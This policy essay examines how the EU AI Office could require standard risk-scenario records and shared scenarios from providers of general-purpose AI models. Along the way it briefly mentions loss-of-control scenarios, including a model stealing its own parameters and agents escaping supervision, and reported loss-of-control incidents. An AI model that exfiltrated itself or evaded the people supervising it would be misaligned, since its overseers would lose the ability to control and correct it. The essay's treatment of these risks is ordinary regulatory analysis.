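The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to complete one template, a summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have supplied only sketchy information or none. Developers would probably respond the same way to a template for scenarios unless officials followed up. The template would at least make omissions easier to see, because an empty box is more obvious than a missing paragraph in a long report.

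A minimum procedure might require a provider to write out the steps to harm, search incident records, get private estimates from five outside experts, run one reverse stress test and keep a list of rejected scenarios. Officials could check that the provider did all this, but they couldn't compare the results of two providers that followed the procedure and based their scenarios on different attackers.

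Shared scenarios solve that problem but need a lot of experts. If 15 providers each assessed eight shared scenarios with nine experts per scenario, they would need to fill 15 × 8 × 9 = 1,080 places. SaferAI could recruit only nine experts for its whole study of hacking. One central panel per scenario would need only 8 × 9 = 72 places in total. The panels could estimate each factor for several levels of model capability, and each provider would look up the values for its own model's level. But any mistake by a panel would appear in all 15 providers' reports.

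Prescribed parameters matter because a provider's assumptions can hide the effect of its model. Suppose provider A's model gives attackers of a hospital operator a success rate of 0.105, and A assumes 30 criminal groups. Provider B's model is more dangerous, with a success rate of 0.15, but B assumes only 10 groups:

A: 30 × 5 × 0.105 × €4m = €63m a year

B: 10 × 5 × 0.15 × €4m = €30m a year

If both calculations use 30 groups, B's figure rises to €90m and the ranking reverses. It would be better to prescribe how many groups there would be without the model than how many there would be with it, since a model may draw new criminals into the business. A badly chosen number would push every provider's estimate in the same direction.

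### A minimum scenario record

A template for scenarios could consist of one record per scenario, two or three pages long. For the attack on a hospital operator, it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The version on sale, with its current safeguards |
| Systemic risk | Cyber offence; weaker models can't find this kind of flaw |
| Actor | Groups of about five experienced criminals who want money |
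| Access | A stolen business account |
| Steps | Entry, spread, disruption, lasting harm; a second route through stolen records |
| Evidence for each step | Dated test results, studies of past outages, and findings that would count against the step |
| Harm and how it spreads | Patients of one operator; others run the same software |
| Baseline | What the same groups could do with tools available on a stated date |
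| Estimates | Ranges for probability and severity, who gave them, and how the provider combined them |
| Breaking point | Under severe assumptions, losses pass the limit at about 661 attempts a year |
| Conditions for reopening | Criminals share an attack before a patch exists |
| Origin | A hospital manager suggested it at a workshop |
| Variants rejected or merged | A lone amateur: unlikely to get beyond the first step |
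| Withheld from the public | Details of the flaw; the conclusion doesn't depend on them |

For loss of control, the actor field would describe the AI agent, its permissions and the people who supervise it. The provider might list the safeguards that would all have to fail instead of giving a probability. The form should accept "unknown" with a reason, because providers that must enter a number they don't know will make one up.

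The baseline and the rejected variants are probably the most useful fields, since providers now use different baselines and can leave out the variants they rejected. Scenarios that nobody thought of will still be missing, but the origin field would show whether every idea came from the same few employees.

### Existing proposals

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is almost a ready-made template, and any company may copy it. It draws mainly on the third draft of the Code. For each risk, it gives a tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable, a justification, hypothetical scenarios, benchmarks, safeguards and the limits of those safeguards. The six scenarios for cyber offence include a worm that does $10–100 billion of damage, power cuts of more than a week and a model that steals its own parameters. The framework leaves radiological weapons out of a tier on the grounds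 that even a successful attack would probably kill few people.

Each scenario is only a few sentences long, and the cyber scenarios have no baseline or probability. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe the wording and that developers can adapt it. Still, as with any template that includes sample answers, a company could paste in all six scenarios unchanged and appear to comply with Measure 2.2.

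Among its nine recommendations on biological risk, GovAI proposes that providers report uplift in a standardised format and link each capability threshold to a named response. It also finds that providers pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms from the public. In the scenario record, the provider would need a separate entry under "access" for each way of reaching the model. Separate entries would have made it easier to notice that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover contractors.

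In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, published in Tech Policy Press, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where providers make choices that look technical but depend on values. Providers would record their decisions in it and state the principles behind them, but could decide as they liked. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss an ability but more likely to report one that the model lacks. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI's document does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

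The taxonomy would suit scenarios well, because choosing a baseline year or defining severe harm is the kind of decision it covers. The AI Office could use it to see which providers are consistent outliers. However, their results would still not be comparable, and a provider could answer every entry with a standard paragraph about balancing safety and usefulness.

Touzet and colleagues go furthest towards compulsory risk modelling. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that mature sectors often make risk modelling compulsory and align it with international standards. In one possible version for AI, regulators would require developers to model scenarios and the dependencies between steps, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The paper leaves policymakers to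 set the limits.

All five sectors also combine probabilistic requirements with deterministic ones. A probabilistic rule might limit the yearly chance of an accident, while a deterministic rule requires a design to withstand a given event however unlikely it is. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can offer strong deterministic guarantees for today's opaque models. A weaker substitute could be to require every provider to show what would happen in a shared scenario, even if it thinks the scenario improbable. Numerical limits are harder to defend at present, since the choice of assumptions can change an estimate much more than the choice of model.

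GovAI and SaferAI, where most of the Touzet team works, also belong to a consortium that won an AI Office contract for technical help on CBRN risks, according to SecureBio (2026), another member. This commercial link to the regulator doesn't discredit their proposals, but the AI Office should hear from people other than its contractors before it adopts one.

### Legal routes

| Route | What it can bind | Status in December 2026 |
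|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | Nobody directly, but it shows what officials will look for | In use for other parts of the Code |
| Revision of the Code | Signatories | Not yet done; the July 2025 text applies |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody, but providers that follow it are presumed to comply | The Commission had not requested one by October |
| Common specifications | Providers follow them or justify an equivalent | Unavailable until a request for a standard has failed |
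| Act giving the Code general validity | Potentially all providers | The Code is still voluntary |
| Act amending the Act's list of required documents | All providers, on documentation only | Not used for scenarios |

Guidance is the fastest route. The European Commission's October analysis of Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk inside a company, interprets the wording in light of its context, its purpose and general principles of EU law, and derives practical priorities from that interpretation. The AI Office could interpret "appropriate" in Measure 2.2 the same way and conclude, for example, that a scenario is appropriate only if it is detailed enough for the later stages. If a signatory disagreed, only the EU's courts could settle the matter.

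A revised Code could include the record itself. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, but companies would still decide whether to sign. A demanding method might lead some signatories to leave, and the AI Office would then lose their commitments on many other subjects.

Harmonised standards would give providers the most legal certainty, because under the Act only a provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it complies with whatever the standard covers. But standards take years to develop. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. At that pace, if the Commission requested standards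 for general-purpose models in January 2027, the first would appear in mid-2030.

The Commission can also adopt binding acts. The Act as passed in 2024 let it issue common specifications if a requested standard wasn't delivered or fell short. Under Article 56, the Commission could approve a code of practice and give that code general validity across the EU, or set common rules if no adequate code existed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act on 8 July, so the Commission would have to use these powers as they now stand.

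A less obvious option is Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office, including evaluation strategies and results for models with systemic risk. Article 53(6) of the 2024 text lets the Commission amend the annex as technology develops, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission added a scenario record to the list, the requirement would apply even to Meta and every other provider that hasn't signed the full Code or its safety chapter. The Commission couldn't use the annex to dictate how providers develop scenarios, and a provider might challenge even the record requirement as a new duty rather than a change to documentation.

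### What the AI Office has asked for so far

The AI Office can also request information directly from each provider. Its letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers of the most advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

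Virkkunen's list doesn't include how companies write scenarios. The AI Office came closer to that subject in the autumn, when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments. A truthful answer would show whether an incident had led to a new scenario.

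Companies must answer formal requests from the AI Office and may be fined if they ignore a repeated one. The AI Office could therefore send every provider of a model with systemic risk the same scenario record and ask for three completed examples. It would need to justify the request as part of checking compliance, but would not have to wait for a new Code. The answers would also show which fields confuse people before the record's format becomes permanent.

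The Commission is testing another form in this way. Uuk describes the draft, a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain organisations must carry out before using high-risk AI systems. Volunteers can try the template and anybody can comment until 15 January 2027. Those organisations must use it once it is final. The Act expressly requires the AI Office to write this template, but has no such provision for scenarios.

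### Requirements in the United States

American rules focus on disclosure and audits and specify little about method. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk and take account of national and international standards, but each developer chooses its own approach. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits may encourage developers to keep more uniform records, because auditors need records to check.

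The White House accord, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards might cover risk scenarios, but the word "controls" suggests they will focus on how companies organise their safety work. California's reference to international standards may matter more in the long run, because a European method that became an international standard would be relevant to American frameworks too.

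### Banks and online platforms

European bank supervisors already use both common scenarios, as in the European Banking Authority's stress test, and scenarios specific to each bank, as in the European Central Bank's reverse stress test. Only the largest banks take part in the common test, which spares small banks the burden.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives companies more choice of method. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year. It names four groups of risk, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, and lists factors to examine, such as the systems that recommend posts. It does not prescribe a method or a scale. The companies must also pay for yearly independent audits and publish reports. Their first public assessments, from late 2024, varied widely in format and in how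 they scored risk.

In November 2024, the Commission adopted compulsory templates for the same platforms' reports on content moderation. Those reports consist largely of counts, such as how many posts a company removed and why, which are much easier to standardise than descriptions of how something might go wrong. The law also expressly empowered the Commission to set those templates. This precedent is a reason to start with the parts of a scenario that are easiest to define, such as the date of the baseline or the unit of harm.

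### The case for flexibility

Nobody yet knows which method works best for frontier AI. No trial has shown that teams using a prescribed method write better scenarios about AI models, and the evidence from chemical plants and reactors is mixed. A method that looked sensible in early 2026 might have had teams start with a human attacker, and so miss the break-in at Hugging Face. If that method were in a standard, correcting it could take years. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast.

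A common method can also give everybody the same blind spot. Suppose each of ten providers has a 20% chance of noticing a certain route to harm. If they search independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If providers all work through the same list with the same questions, the chance may be little better than 20%. Their searches are not fully independent anyway, since they read the same papers and hire from the same small group, but the loss could still be large. Officials might not notice the loss, because ten matching reports look reassuring.

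Requiring common methods can also lead to box-ticking. A company that has to complete forty records will give the job to people who are good at completing records. Its best researchers may stop mentioning unusual ideas once they learn that each one only creates another form. Lawyers will prefer wording that has been accepted before. The documents become tidier each year, but the provider may learn less about its model than it would from a few weeks of unstructured argument.

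Cost is a further objection. Anthropic or OpenAI could easily afford to develop eight scenarios with human experts, but a smaller company may lack the staff to organise eight expert panels while preparing a release. If hundreds of models pass the compute threshold, many of their makers will be in this position. The requirement would also protect rich companies from competitors, because only rich companies could follow it easily.

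EU law gives some of these objections legal force. The principle of proportionality requires that a measure be suitable for its aim, that no lighter measure would work as well, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to model evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They want regulators to weigh the burden against a provider's size and capacity, and find that nobody has a good method for comparing the value of different evaluations. A compulsory method for scenarios would face the same difficulty, since the AI Office would have to show that the method achieves something a simple template doesn't.

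### The case for a common minimum

Most of these objections apply to detailed procedures and prescribed numbers, and much less to a short record. A provider that has thought seriously about the hospital attack already knows who the attackers are, what baseline it used and which variants it dropped, so writing this down takes a few hours. If the provider doesn't know, the requirement is useful because it exposes that gap.

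The immaturity of the field is also a reason to keep common records. If every company uses its own terms and baseline, nobody can tell which method predicts incidents better. Companies also learn little from each other's different methods if they keep their scenarios to themselves. In the example of the ten providers, the one that notices the danger helps the other nine only if it tells somebody who can pass the warning on.

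Small providers have a stronger complaint, but a company's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous. Mougan and colleagues suggest limiting the burden without exempting anybody, by starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the cheap ones don't settle the question. In their example, an attacker uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. One benchmark, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the relevant code, which makes the task unrealistically easy. If the model clearly fails even then, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If it succeeds, the regulator can ask for BountyBench or for CyberGym, which is more realistic still but apparently costs the most.

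Scenarios could work the same way. A provider would write a short record for each one and run the cheapest test of its most demanding step. If the model clearly can't complete that step, and the attackers have no other route, the provider could stop there. This approach depends on the test being good at drawing out what the model can do.

### A mixed design

The best design probably combines a compulsory record for every scenario with a small set of shared scenarios, and leaves providers free to decide everything else. The shared set might contain two scenarios for each of the Code's four specified risks. Mougan and colleagues argue that the principle of proportionality encourages regulators to pick specific cases that represent a much wider range, which supports keeping the shared set small.

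Providers shouldn't write the shared scenarios, for the same reason that banks don't write the recession scenario in the European Banking Authority's stress test. The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, could write them instead. The European Commission says the panel is already scoping work on cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. The AI Office could first collect outside suggestions, as it is doing for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. According to the Commission's *Call for participants*, experts send in proposals, the AI Office combines them into one document, and selected participants comment on it before they meet.

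The AI Office would prescribe the baseline date, the number of attackers without the model and the unit of harm for the shared misuse scenarios only. Providers that thought these values wrong could add a second estimate using their own. Such numbers would be mostly invented for loss of control, so providers could instead answer factual questions in that shared scenario, such as what share of agent activity they monitor and how long they take to stop an agent.

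Each provider would also submit any number of its own scenarios, including at least one proposed by someone outside the company. These would protect against shared blind spots, and the AI Office should use them to update the common set. If one provider describes a route to harm that applies to others, a version without its trade secrets could replace an old scenario the following year. Good candidates for replacement would be old scenarios that every model plainly fails to carry out, or that every provider now answers with the same paragraph.

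Providers could still focus only on the eight scenarios that officials compare, and add narrow safeguards that stop only those attacks. To counter this, the AI Office could change details without notice, for instance by replacing the hospital software with a payroll program and asking for a new answer within a month. It would also have to keep the dangerous parts of the biological scenarios confidential, because many more people would see a shared scenario than one in a single company's file.

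The AI Office could begin in 2027 by requesting a few records and issuing guidance on how to complete them. It could add the record to the Code at the next revision, after seeing how providers had used it. The shared scenarios should wait for a pilot in which several teams assess the same model, because if teams interpret a scenario differently, providers' answers will look comparable when they aren't.
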